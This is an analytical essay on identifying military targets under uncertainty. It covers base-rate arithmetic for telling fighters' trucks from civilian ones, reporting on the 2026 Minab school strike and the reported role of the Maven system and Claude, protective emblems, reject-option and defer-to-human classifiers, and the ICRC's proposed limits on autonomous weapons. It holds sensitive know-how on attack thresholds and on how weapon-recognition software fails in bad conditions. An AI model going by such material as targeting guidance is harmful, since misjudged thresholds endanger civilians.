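The 91% chance depends heavily on the 0.1% false-sighting rate, which has to cover every way a civilian truck can seem to carry a gun, including software mistakes. If the true rate were 1%, about 10 civilian trucks would seem to have guns and the chance would fall to about 50%. A trial on 100 civilian trucks could easily produce no false sightings at either rate, so it would take a much larger trial to distinguish them.

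About 989 trucks have no visible gun, and ten of them belong to the fighters. The chance that any one of these trucks is theirs is therefore about 1%. Not seeing a gun halves the probability, but it doesn't prove that the truck is civilian.

Most cues are much weaker evidence than a gun. Suppose half of the fighters' 20 trucks drive at night without headlights, and so do 10% of the 980 civilian trucks. That makes the habit five times as common among the fighters, but it still amounts to 10 of their trucks and 98 civilian ones. A truck driving this way therefore has only about a 9% chance of being a fighters' truck.

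A second cue, such as stopping at a certain farm, might also be five times as common among fighters. If the two cues are independent within each group, 5 of the fighters' trucks and about 10 civilian trucks will show both, and the chance that a truck showing both belongs to fighters rises from 9% to about 34%. But perhaps people switch off their headlights on the road to that farm because drones have attacked cars there. In the extreme case, the trucks that stop at the farm are exactly the ones that drive without lights, so the second cue adds no information and the chance stays at 9%.

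Repetition can be hard to spot in an intelligence file. If an informant mentions a truck, a liaison officer passes the story on, and a second agency reports it under its own name, an analyst may count one sighting as three. Raising the probability from 2% to above 90% would take four independent cues of this strength, and it is hard to think of four ordinary driving habits that are unrelated.

Evidence can also lower the probability, though a team hunting for targets may not look for it. Suppose there is a 34% chance that a truck belongs to the fighters, and then a reliable neighbor says it belongs to the village plumber, who is out on a job. If neighbors give such accounts ten times as often for civilian trucks as for the fighters' trucks, the chance drops to about 5%.

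### How analysts state their confidence

Analysts rarely have ratios like these. They combine images, intercepts, informants and public information, then put the result into words. Under ICD 203, a directive that American intelligence agencies follow, analysts are supposed to describe how good their sources are, separate information from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. The directive also defines "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80% and "very likely" as 80 to 95%.

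The directive separates likelihood from confidence, which describes how solid the basis for a judgment is. An analyst who had carefully counted the pickups in our district could say with high confidence that a given plain truck has almost no chance of being the fighters'. Another, relying on one new informant, might call a truck "likely" to be theirs but have low confidence in that judgment. A commander who hears only "high confidence" or only "likely" could easily misread the assessment. Analysts sometimes confuse the two themselves, and the Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations and intelligence staffs use different terms for certainty.

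Words like "likely" also make it easy to miss how uncertainty builds up when one inference depends on another. Suppose an analyst thinks it 80% likely that a phone belongs to a fighter. If it does, there is an 80% chance that the phone is in a certain pickup, and if it is there, an 80% chance that the truck is on a military errand and not a family visit. The chance that all three are true is about 51%, which is too low for the directive's "likely". People find this arithmetic awkward and tend to accept or reject each uncertain report outright, so an analyst who accepts all three will brief the commander as if the matter were settled.

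A directive doesn't guarantee good practice. In 2022 Congress ordered yearly training in these standards for the next five years, presumably because it thought analysts were not applying them well enough. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I makes commanders partly responsible too, saying they must call for more information even if their doubt is slight.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, between 170 and 264 students were there. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182.

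The school building stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports, from an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, that the building had once been part of that base. A wall separating it from the rest of the base appeared between 2013 and 2016. The doubt rule names schools, but it can't help if the attacker's files list the building as a barracks and nobody doubts them.

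*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how such files normally work. U.S. Central Command keeps a list of fixed targets in Iran that analysts have compiled over decades and military lawyers have reviewed. In the last day or two before a strike, people look at each target again. If something seems wrong, they can request a software comparison of new and old satellite images. The images of Minab showed new walls and a separate entrance, and business listings named the school. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had requested a comparison.

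Minab is an easier recognition problem than two identical pickups because the building's appearance had changed along with its use. But someone had to compare an old picture with a new one to notice the change.

The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that one analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. In a July letter to the defense secretary, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the building had stayed on the list and why officials had kept revalidating it as a military target.

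An official who revalidates an entry on a target list by rereading the old file adds no new evidence. The entry's reliability depends on when somebody last obtained new information about how people were using the place. Suppose 3% of the military buildings on a list pass into civilian use every year. After ten years without new information, about 26% of the entries will be wrong, no matter how many times officials have reapproved them. Information about a requisitioned truck can become that unreliable in an afternoon.

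Commanders may also have known that the information was old. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two of CNN's anonymous sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", to supply targets quickly at the start of the war.

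### What is known about the role of AI

According to the Arms Control Association, senior officials said the Pentagon had relied on Maven to identify priority targets in the campaign and help choose weapons for them. Maven included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which Claude scanned and summarized documents while other parts of Maven suggested and ranked targets.

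Reports also differ on what caused the Minab strike. Albergotti's sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain the lists. A Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) likewise reported that an intelligence error was probably the cause. But Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

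Both accounts could be true. If the database listed the school as part of a naval base, software that ranked the entries might well have recommended the school without malfunctioning. Albergotti suggests that AI would probably not have made the original mistake, because it can take in far more images and public records than people can. He may be right if someone had given it that task and access to those records, but software that read only the target database would have repeated the mistake faster.

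Speed may have mattered in another way. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. People had prepared many of those targets long before, so the average doesn't measure how long they considered each one. Still, someone had to recheck the whole list in the last day or two. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of such decisions.

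The organizations involved have said little. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed in the war. Palantir has since said there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). In November, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) described a new focus on civilian protection in the company's message to Washington. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played in the strike (Stan, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*, 2026).

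The Pentagon's investigator reportedly submitted a first version of the findings in April. A U.S. official told CNN that the matter had since needed further investigation because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. CNN's other sources complained that leaders had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. The official replied that the investigation was meant to replace such a review. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that the Pentagon still had not released the findings by November 26.

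The case that outdated intelligence was to blame is fairly strong, though it rests largely on anonymous officials. The public still doesn't know whether Maven put the school forward as a target, what information it used if it did, whether Claude processed any document about the site, or what the person who approved the strike saw on the screen. Minab is good evidence of the danger of stale records, but without those details we can conclude little about whether AI reduces or increases that danger.

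### Markings in the dark

Civilians can also try to supply the missing information by marking their vehicles. World Central Kitchen, an American food charity, had put its logo on the roofs of its cars in Gaza. On the night of April 1, 2024, an Israeli drone hit three of them one after another within about four minutes and killed seven aid workers.

According to the Israeli military's inquiry, the drone team had seen a gunman on one of the aid trucks that the cars were escorting. When the cars left the warehouse without the trucks, a commander wrongly assumed that gunmen were inside them. The team also thought it saw someone carry a rifle into a car, though it was probably a bag. The charity had cleared its movements with the military in advance, but the details did not reach the team. The team could not see the logos through the drone's camera in the dark.

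A working marking or the convoy plan might have saved the people in the convoy. The team instead relied on having seen a gunman on a truck, and treated that as evidence about other vehicles. Seeing a gunman on one truck is only weak evidence about the car beside it, even if it is strong evidence about the truck.

At night, a thermal camera records heat instead of color. Red and white paint at the same temperature give off nearly the same amount of heat, so a red cross fades into its white background. Sunshine may warm the two colors differently and bring out a faint outline, but this is unreliable. Radar is no better at showing the cross because its waves mostly pass through a thin coat of ordinary paint and bounce off the metal underneath.

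*A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two British armored vehicles of the same type, one belonging to engineers and the other to medics. Only small painted emblems distinguish them. The problem is the same as with the two pickups, except that the law protects the medics' vehicle even though it is built like a military one. The researchers doubt that the software in current drones and missiles could tell the two vehicles apart.

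Each submunition in the SMArt 155 artillery shell checks an object's shape, material and temperature, and attacks if two of the three match. An armored ambulance could match all three, and a red cross on its side would not affect any of them.

### An emblem for every sensor

Hinck and colleagues, who work mostly at universities of the German armed forces, propose an emblem that weapons could detect at several frequencies. It would combine passive signs, active signals such as an exchange with the weapon's radar, and software trained to recognize them. Some of the parts are simple, such as a strip of metal foil, which can stand out to a thermal camera because it gives off much less heat than paint, or a metal corner reflector, which gives a bright radar echo. Additional Protocol I and its annex already allow medical services to use light signals, radio signals and electronic identification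 as well as painted emblems.

The emblem would work only if attackers cooperated. Their weapons would need sensors that could detect the emblem and software that stopped the attack when they did. The researchers note that small drones often drop grenades that have no sensors, so the drone's operator would have to see the emblem on a screen.

The people making the decision also have to know about the emblem. Hinck and colleagues point out that attacks have hit protected facilities even after someone had sent their GPS coordinates to the warring parties. They cite the 2015 American air strike on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people.

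The ICRC's digital emblem sounds similar, but it would help hackers working for a military recognize and spare the computers, servers and networks of hospitals and Red Cross organizations. It would not help a missile recognize an ambulance. Its designers have run into a problem that also affects vehicles, which is that attackers won't check for an emblem if checking gives the attack away. A design from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, therefore lets anyone verify the digital emblem without standing out from ordinary visitors.

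An ambulance could carry a beacon that replies only when a weapon signals it, but this exchange could reveal the weapon. A beacon that transmits all the time avoids this problem, but it reveals the ambulance's location to everyone, including forces that attack medics on purpose. Foil and reflectors don't transmit, but they also make the ambulance easier to find.

### False markings and missing ones

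Anyone can copy a red cross, and could also copy one made of foil. Using the emblem to disguise military transport is illegal, but the ban itself may make the disguise attractive to people willing to break the law.

Suppose that 30 of the 980 civilian pickups in our district carry a medical emblem and none of the fighters' trucks do. Every truck with the emblem is then civilian. If the fighters put a false emblem on just one truck, 1 in 31 marked trucks is theirs, or about 3%, compared with still about 2% of unmarked trucks. A program that learned only from these numbers would rate marked trucks as slightly more likely than unmarked ones to belong to the fighters. The other 30 trucks would keep the same legal protection, and even a misused medical vehicle normally loses its protection only after a warning is ignored.

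Hinck and colleagues suggest using encryption and authentication to make copying harder. A beacon could send a message that only an approved organization can sign, with the time and place included so that nobody could record it and play it back elsewhere. This would stop most forgeries. The signature would prove who issued the marking, but it would not show that the beacon is still in its assigned ambulance or that the ambulance is carrying patients rather than shells.

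A more common mistake might be to treat every unmarked vehicle as military. The red cross is reserved for medical and religious services and the Red Cross movement, so a family or a baker who painted one on a truck would be misusing it. Most civilian vehicles will therefore never carry an emblem. If no markings are false, 20 of the 970 unmarked pickups belong to the fighters, so finding no emblem raises the chance that a pickup is theirs from 2% to about 2.1%. A weapon that attacked every unmarked pickup of that model would hit 20 lawful targets and 950 civilian trucks.

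## When should a system hold back, and what should happen next?

When software can't tell whether a pickup is military, it can abstain or defer instead of guessing. Abstaining means giving no identification and making no attack, while deferring means passing the case to a person or another source of information. Engineers had a basic rule for abstaining by 1970. To use it on a road full of pickups, someone still has to supply reliable probabilities and decide how much worse one kind of mistake is than another.

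### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) analyzes recognition systems that may reject a case instead of classifying it. A wrong answer carries a loss. Rejecting does too, because someone must then handle the case another way, but that loss is usually smaller. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form of the best policy, which is to reject whenever the expected loss from answering reaches the loss from rejecting.

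*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains the rule for two classes. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for a rejection. On the earlier road with armored carriers and civilian trucks, the system should answer "carrier" if the probability of a carrier is above 80%, answer "truck" if it is below 20%, and reject everything in between. The system doesn't need the exact probability, because 88% and 96% both lead to "carrier".

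If the penalty for rejecting a case is lowered, the system rejects more cases and makes fewer errors, but it gives up more correct answers for each further error it avoids. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains that the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the rejection threshold. When a system rejects every case with at least a 20% chance of error, cases near that threshold are wrong about one time in five, so rejecting 100 more of them avoids about 20 errors and gives up about 80 correct answers. At a 2% threshold, rejecting another 100 avoids only about 2 errors.

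Researchers now call this approach selective classification. They measure a system's coverage, the share of cases it answers, and its error rate on those cases. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured both on 10,000 small photographs in ten classes. The network was right 92.9% of the time when it had to answer every case. With a threshold meant to keep the error rate below 5%, it answered 84.8% of the cases and got 2.05% of those wrong. Of the roughly 1,500 photographs it declined, it would have gotten about 530 wrong and nearly 1,000 right.

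With the same network, an ideal system that ranked all its correct answers above all its wrong ones could have answered 92.9% of the cases without error. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, attribute the shortfall of real systems to several causes, including "Bayes noise", which is ambiguity in the data that no classifier can remove. Identical pickups are an extreme case. Every truck gets the same 2%, so the system cannot rank them, and any threshold accepts all of them or none.

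### A threshold for attack

Chow's rule also works when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose a commander weights a wrongful attack on a civilian truck 19 times as heavily as a missed target. If *p* is the probability that a truck is a lawful target, attacking has an expected cost of 19 × (1 − *p*), and holding fire has an expected cost of *p*. Attacking costs less only if

*19 × (1 − p) < p*, which means *p > 19/20*, or 95%.

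Below 95%, the weights rule out an attack. The pickups in our district, where fighters use 20 of 1,000, give these results:

| What the observer knows | Chance of a lawful target | Cost of attacking | Cost of holding fire | Weight at which the costs are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the model** | 2% | 18.6 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **It drives without headlights** | 9% | 17.3 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| **It also stops at a certain farm** | 34% | 12.5 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
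| **It seems to carry a mounted gun** | 91% | 1.7 | 0.91 | 10 |

All four fail. The last column gives the weight at which each decision would change. To attack a plain pickup, a commander would have to consider a missed target about 49 times as bad as hitting a civilian truck. The truck with the apparent gun is closer to passing, and a commander who used a weight of 5 instead of 19 would attack it.

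The weight of 19 is arbitrary. It gives a round threshold, but no treaty or experiment supports it over 5 or 100. Choosing the weight, like choosing any recognition threshold, is a moral and legal decision.

The stakes also vary from truck to truck. If a pickup may be carrying a bomb toward a crowded barracks, a commander might treat missing it as 10 times worse than an ordinary miss, which would lower the threshold to about 66%. If the commander treated it as 1,000 times worse, the formula would favor attacking a plain pickup even at a 2% probability. IHL doesn't permit an attack on a guess, however much is at stake, so the formula can only add a restriction to the legal test.

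Passing the threshold does not make an attack lawful either. A truck with a 97% chance of being military may be standing beside a full bus, which would raise a question of proportionality. Destroying the truck may offer no military advantage, or the crew may have skipped an easy check. The doubt rule still applies to any remaining doubt.

So far the only choices have been to attack or hold fire. Suppose someone can also check a truck, that the check would settle its status, and that checking is a tenth as bad as missing a target. Checking is then the best choice for any truck with a 10% to about 99.5% chance of being a lawful target. The system should let the 2% and 9% trucks go and have someone check the 34% and 91% trucks. The threshold for attacking without a check rises from 95% to 99.5%, because acting on existing evidence is harder to justify when it is easy to find out more. If checking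 is nearly as bad as missing the target, for instance because the truck will be gone by then, the threshold falls back toward 95%.

These thresholds work only if the probabilities are right. For a single threshold fixed in advance, a tester who wants 95% confidence that at least 95% of approved targets are lawful needs 59 correct approvals in a row. Someone would have to establish what each of those 59 trucks was doing. The result would hold only for places with similar trucks, roads and fighters.

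### Confidence in bad weather

Gogulapati's threshold guaranteed, with 95% confidence, that the true error rate on accepted photographs was below 5%, provided that future photographs came from the same source as the 1,000 used to set it. The guarantee covers the average over many photographs, not any single one, and it no longer holds if conditions change. With only 250 photographs, Gogulapati could not certify any threshold at the 5% level for two of the five scoring methods tested. A military program with few verified examples may have the same problem.

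In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image-recognition networks, half of them trained on satellite or aerial pictures, on overhead images with and without artificial cloud, motion blur and sensor noise. On clean images, a network's confidence helped separate its right answers from its wrong ones. As the images got worse, the benefit of abstaining on the 10% of images where a network was least confident shrank to nothing. For the most overconfident networks, abstaining lowered accuracy on the remaining images. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet the networks still answered for nearly every image.

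The usual corrections to confidence scores did little. Temperature scaling, which rescales all the scores by one factor, left the satellite-trained networks' confidence about 40 percentage points off under moderately heavy cloud, because the researchers had fitted it to clean images. Rabanser and Papernot add that rescaling rarely changes the order of the scores, so a wrong answer that ranked above a right one usually still does. Another method roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

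The networks in these tests classified whole scenes, not vehicles, and Lehmann and colleagues added only a simple final layer to each. A network fully retrained for the task might do better. Still, the pattern should worry a drone crew, because smoke or cloud would make the software wrong more often without making it flag more cases for human review.

Missing footage can cause a similar problem. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that the confidence of Google's Gemini model changed only modestly when it was given a third of a video's frames. A person who saw a truck for two seconds instead of six would probably be less sure about what happened around it.

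*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee good results under every possible change of conditions unless it assumes something about the change or is allowed to abstain. But a system also needs a basis for deciding when to abstain, and Lehmann and colleagues' results suggest that its own confidence is a poor guide in bad conditions. *Learning When to Stop* also describes a variant in which a system rejects a whole set of new data at once. A crew could apply this by comparing the ground, weather and traffic with the test conditions before a mission, and turning off automatic recognition for the entire flight if they differ too much.

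### Matching the remedy to the problem

The right response depends on why the system is uncertain, so a single "uncertain" light on the operator's screen would not help much. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, where the model can't recover the right answer from its input, from novelty rejection, where the input is too unlike the training data. For the pickups, it also helps to treat a poor image as a separate case.

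If the image is poor, the drone should take another look. The system's confidence can stay high on bad images, so the decision to look again should depend on something it can measure directly, such as the distance to the truck, the number of pixels the truck covers or the amount of cloud. For example, the infrared detector that did well at up to 2.5 kilometers and badly at 3 could have a fixed maximum range.

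If the object or the viewing angle is unfamiliar, the system should reject the case. For radar, Shaya suggests sending a case to an analyst when the image's angle is far from the nearest library view of a candidate vehicle.

This check has to cover every vehicle that could plausibly be on the road, including those the software didn't name. Suppose the library has steep views of armored carriers but only shallow views of farm trucks. The software could then mistake a farm truck seen from a steep angle for an armored carrier, and checking only the carrier views would not reveal the gap.

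Someone also has to decide what counts as a large gap. Accuracy in Shaya's tests had already fallen a long way at 15 degrees, so the limit for a weapon should probably be well below that, but those tests can't show how far below.

Shaya's rule also misses vehicles that aren't in the library, such as a farmer's home-built trailer. A system might detect these by measuring how far an object lies from known examples in the network's internal representation. Gogulapati found this distance worse than ordinary confidence at spotting errors, scoring 0.82 against 0.92 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. But those tests used only clean, familiar photographs, so they don't show whether distance would catch an unfamiliar trailer. Lehmann and colleagues consider signals of this kind promising for changed conditions but haven't shown that abstaining based on them works.

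When military and civilian trucks look identical, telling them apart requires a source that can show what each truck is being used for, such as a patrol, an intercepted call or an aid organization's list of vehicles.

A weapon with only a camera and no link to such a source can't apply that remedy, so every plain pickup it detects will fail the threshold. Its designers should therefore leave pickups out of the target profile. Including them has no benefit and adds a risk, because one wrong base rate in the settings could push every pickup over the threshold at once.

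### Who gets the case, and what they get

Chow's rule assigns a fixed penalty to rejection, but in practice the right penalty depends on who takes the case. A method called "learning to defer" therefore trains software to account for the strengths of both the machine and the person. Suppose the software identifies 99% of vehicles correctly in clear weather and 85% in snow, while an analyst identifies 95% in both. A system that has learned to defer would keep the clear-weather cases and pass the snowy ones to the analyst, if the gain in accuracy justified the analyst's time.

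Some methods choose among several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) tested new training methods on artificial data for which a nearly error-free division of labor existed. The new methods brought the whole system close to 100% accuracy, while older methods did not find this division. On data without such a solution, the new methods only matched the older ones. Other research, cited in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), studies how to limit each expert's workload.

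Deferring to an expert helps only if the expert is better than the machine at some of the cases. When a military and a civilian pickup look identical, an analyst who sees the same picture does no better than the machine, so deferring only adds delay. An analyst who can phone someone for more information may do much better. The system should therefore choose whom to ask based more on what they can find out than on how well they read images.

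Suppose the software detects a pickup with what looks like a machine gun and leaves the decision to the operator. A bad message would give a score of 0.99 and ask the operator to approve or abort. The score is only for identifying the vehicle's model, so the operator learns nothing about how the vehicle is being used, but is still likely to approve because of automation bias.

A useful message would state that the camera filmed the truck only from above and that the long object in the bed could be a gun or a drilling rig. It would include the local base rate, who estimated it and when. It would list the operator's remaining options, such as sending the drone lower for a side view, which would take four minutes, or asking the liaison officer whether a well-drilling crew is working nearby. It would also give the time remaining before the truck reaches the town or the drone runs low on fuel,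 and what the drone will do if the operator doesn't reply.

The U.S. Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires controls that trained operators can readily understand. It also requires feedback on the system's status and clear indications of which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. It doesn't require the system to explain why it is uncertain or to name another source of information.

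Deferring also takes people's time, and if a system defers too often, they will rush their answers. If the software referred all 1,000 pickups to people and each took 20 minutes to check, the work would take 333 hours. Under the earlier rule that lets trucks below 10% go, it would refer only about 11 trucks with apparent guns and about 15 that both drive without headlights and stop at the farm. Checking those would take around 9 hours, which a small team could manage in a day.

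### If nobody answers

An operator may not answer the weapon's request because they are busy with another truck or because the enemy is jamming the link. The designers have to decide in advance what the weapon does in that case. For a pickup on a public road, the default should be not to attack. Without an answer, the weapon has no new information, so a truck that was at 34% before the request is still at 34% after it.

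Holding fire is easier for some weapons than for others. A drone can keep watching or fly home. A loitering munition can circle until its battery runs down, but a missile already on its way leaves only seconds to call off the strike. Any weapon that can't return needs a safe way to end its flight, such as destroying itself over open ground, and its users need to know before launch that such ground is within reach.

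The American directive has such a default. A system must complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints that the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". Paul Scharre of the Washington think tank CNAS notes that the limit on area was new, since the previous version mentioned only time (Scharre, 2023). He also points out that the new text softened the requirement for testing and training, which formerly had to "ensure" that systems behave this way and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they will.

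The Department of Defense also replaced "seek" with "obtain" in its requirement for operator input before a system continues, a change that may matter more when nobody replies. Under the earlier wording, a designer could have argued that a weapon complied by requesting input, even if no one answered. The current wording leaves much less room for that argument.

However, neither version makes doubt about a target's identity a trigger in its own right. A weapon could be within its permitted area and time limit but unable to classify a pickup truck as military or civilian. A commander could close this gap by making a minimum level of certainty one of the "operational constraints". The wording may change soon. According to CSIS, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive and yearly reviews after that. The department doesn't appear to have published a new version yet.

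If a drone loses its link after the operator has chosen a target, whether it should continue depends partly on how much the situation could change before it strikes. Just Security reports that Ukraine's drones in Operation Spider's Web could adjust their course after losing the signal. Their targets were aircraft parked on a military base, which would still be lawful targets a minute later. If the target is a pickup carrying fighters, the fighters may get out or a child may come into view during that minute, and the operator can no longer call off the attack. The case for continuing is weaker when the drone has longer left to fly.

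If the weapon loses sight of the chosen pickup and then finds another of the same model, it should not attack. Under the directive's definitions, a particular model of tank or aircraft doesn't count as a "specific target group". By the same reasoning, neither does a model of pickup, so a weapon that attacked the second truck would be selecting its own target.

Drones may already have attacked targets without an operator's control. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya that attacked supply convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to an operator. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drones were acting autonomously, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this. Supply convoys are also likely to include ordinary trucks.

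Jamming makes it harder to choose what a weapon should do by default when it loses its link to its operator. If it holds fire, the enemy can protect its trucks with a jammer. If it attacks, no one can stop a mistaken strike on civilians on the road. Holding fire is bad for the attacker, but attacking is worse, at least where civilians drive the same vehicles as the enemy.

The opposite default, to fire, can make sense on a warship facing a missile salvo. Few civilian objects fly like an anti-ship missile, and a crew that waits may die. The directive exempts supervised defensive systems of this kind from its special senior review if they engage objects, not people. Even in missile defense, this default can go wrong, as it did when a Patriot battery killed the British crew.

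### What holding back costs

A system that always held fire would never hit a civilian, but it would have no military use. In defining failure, the Department of Defense likewise says that it wants to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting the mission's objectives, and that this doesn't mean "never engaging targets".

The first drawback of holding back is missed targets. With a threshold of 95% and no chance to check, all 20 of the fighters' pickups in our district escape, including the 10 with visible guns. Attacking every truck with an apparent gun would have stopped those 10 but also hit about one civilian truck. The fighters who escaped may go on to kill people, including civilians. A commander who would accept hitting about one civilian truck to stop those 10 pickups isn't obviously unreasonable.

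But the comparison includes only two options, attacking now and never attacking. In most cases a drone can fly lower to see whether the object is a gun or a drilling rig, which takes four minutes and might save the civilian driver without letting the other ten trucks escape. It can also follow a truck until the men get out with their weapons or start shooting. Some trucks will escape in the meantime, and the attacker should count only those, not all ten, as the loss from holding back.

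Waiting can also endanger the attacker's own troops. Soldiers at a checkpoint can't send a case to an analyst while a pickup accelerates toward them. The formula can reflect this by giving a missed target more weight, but the driver may still be a frightened civilian, and people shot at the van near Barisha on similar evidence. A force can do more by giving soldiers time to judge. Barriers, lights and signs far ahead of the checkpoint slow innocent drivers down, and a driver who smashes through them gives the soldiers much better evidence than speed alone. When there is no time, soldiers have to act on a reasonable belief, so they need a different rule from one written for a drone circling far from any fighting.

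The objection about incentives is harder to answer. If the enemy learns that a system never attacks plain pickups, it has a reason to put more fighters in them, which puts families on the road in more danger. Fighters can also exploit software that rejects anything unfamiliar by welding a frame onto an armored carrier to change its appearance.

The size of this effect is unknown. Many fighters would drive pickups for practical reasons whatever the software did. Those who give up armor to avoid recognition lose its protection and usually its heavy weapons, which helps the attacker. A person may still attack a rejected truck once better evidence arrives, and a welded frame on an otherwise armored shape should attract a closer look. The incentive to avoid recognition is strongest if, in practice, nobody checks what a truck is doing after the system defers, and reliable checks weaken it.

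## Should autonomous weapons be confined to objects built for war?

In a paper first published in October 2025, the ICRC proposes a treaty under which autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature. This goes further than leaving plain pickups out of a weapon's target profile. Forces could still attack a pickup carrying fighters, but a person would have to choose it as the target.

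### The case for the restriction

The argument begins with the fact that someone who activates an autonomous weapon knows what kind of object should trigger it, but not which one, or exactly when and where. A pilot who fires a laser-guided missile, by contrast, has a particular truck in view. The ICRC holds that people have to judge whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate that judgment to a machine. It therefore treats the attack as starting when the weapon is activated, because that is their last chance to make the judgment. It points out that Amended Protocol II, the treaty on mines and booby traps, applies several of the rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine, not when a vehicle sets it off.

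The user therefore has to judge attacks before they happen. The ICRC requires "any and all possible strikes" to be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. If a munition will circle over a valley for two hours from noon, the user has to be confident at noon that whatever triggers it at 1:55 will be a military objective at that time.

Users can usually predict that a tank will still be a military objective when the weapon strikes, but this prediction is unreliable for a builder's truck that carries soldiers at ten and is empty by one. Objects that qualify by location or purpose, such as a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, can change status just as quickly. The ICRC concludes that users will find it difficult, if not impossible, to be sure of a target's status in advance unless the target is military by nature.

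Its second reason is that objects built for war are usually easier to recognize. A weapon triggered by the sound and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. But a weapon meant to target utility trucks that soldiers have taken over carries a high risk of attacking similar trucks that civilians are using to flee.

The ICRC proposes other restrictions besides the one on targets. It would limit the area in which autonomous weapons operate, how long they operate and how many strikes they make, and would allow forces to use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A person would have to be able to supervise them and switch them off where feasible. The ICRC would ban any autonomous weapon that targets people or whose effects its user can't predict.

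Restricting the type of target can protect civilians even in an area that is empty when the weapon is activated, because civilians may enter later. If a family drives in, a weapon that attacks only tanks should ignore them, but one that attacks pickups may not. Limiting the area helps when the restriction on target type fails, such as when a bulldozer resembles a tank closely enough to trigger the weapon.

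### When look-alikes make an attack indiscriminate

IHL prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective. The ICRC applies this rule to a weapon that searches for a type of enemy troop carrier. Activating the weapon would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area "could reasonably be expected to trigger" it, or if the user did not know what else might trigger it.

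Troop carriers and other objects built for war are military by nature, but on one view, limiting a target profile to them isn't enough to make an attack lawful. A gunner who fires a sensor-fuzed shell at armor beside a traffic jam would also have to know whether any trucks in the jam match the profile.

The ICRC's test has no minimum number of civilian vehicles and no step for weighing the risk to them against the military gain, and its critics would add both.

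### Wood's reply

In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and laws of war at Hamburg University of Technology, answers critics who say that autonomous weapons can't comply with the rule of distinction. Wood doesn't directly address the ICRC's proposed limit on targets, but much of the reply is relevant to it.

Wood argues that the principle of distinction governs how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. A rifle can't tell a soldier from a child, and the law requires the person holding it to do so. Likewise, poor recognition may make an autonomous weapon unlawful to use in some places but not others, without making the weapon itself illegal.

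Wood adds that in a war between regular armies, recognizing military equipment is often enough to establish that it is a lawful target. The software has to determine, for example, whether an object is a tank. The attacker still has to minimize the danger to nearby civilians and respect proportionality.

Wood accepts that civilian objects will sometimes trigger these weapons. Some anti-tank weapons search for the sound or ground vibrations of a heavy vehicle, which a construction machine can also produce, so the weapon may attack a construction machine in the area. Wood doesn't think this risk automatically makes the attack unlawful. Destroying the tanks may be critical, a more discriminating weapon may not be available, and the risk to civilians may not outweigh the military advantage.

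The two views could lead to opposite decisions. In a hypothetical case, a munition searching for 30 tanks has a 10% chance of hitting the one excavator in the area. The alternative is an artillery barrage with a 25% chance of killing a family in a nearby farmhouse. Wood's reasoning would favor the munition and might even require it. The ICRC's test would rule out the munition if a 10% chance counts as something the user could reasonably expect.

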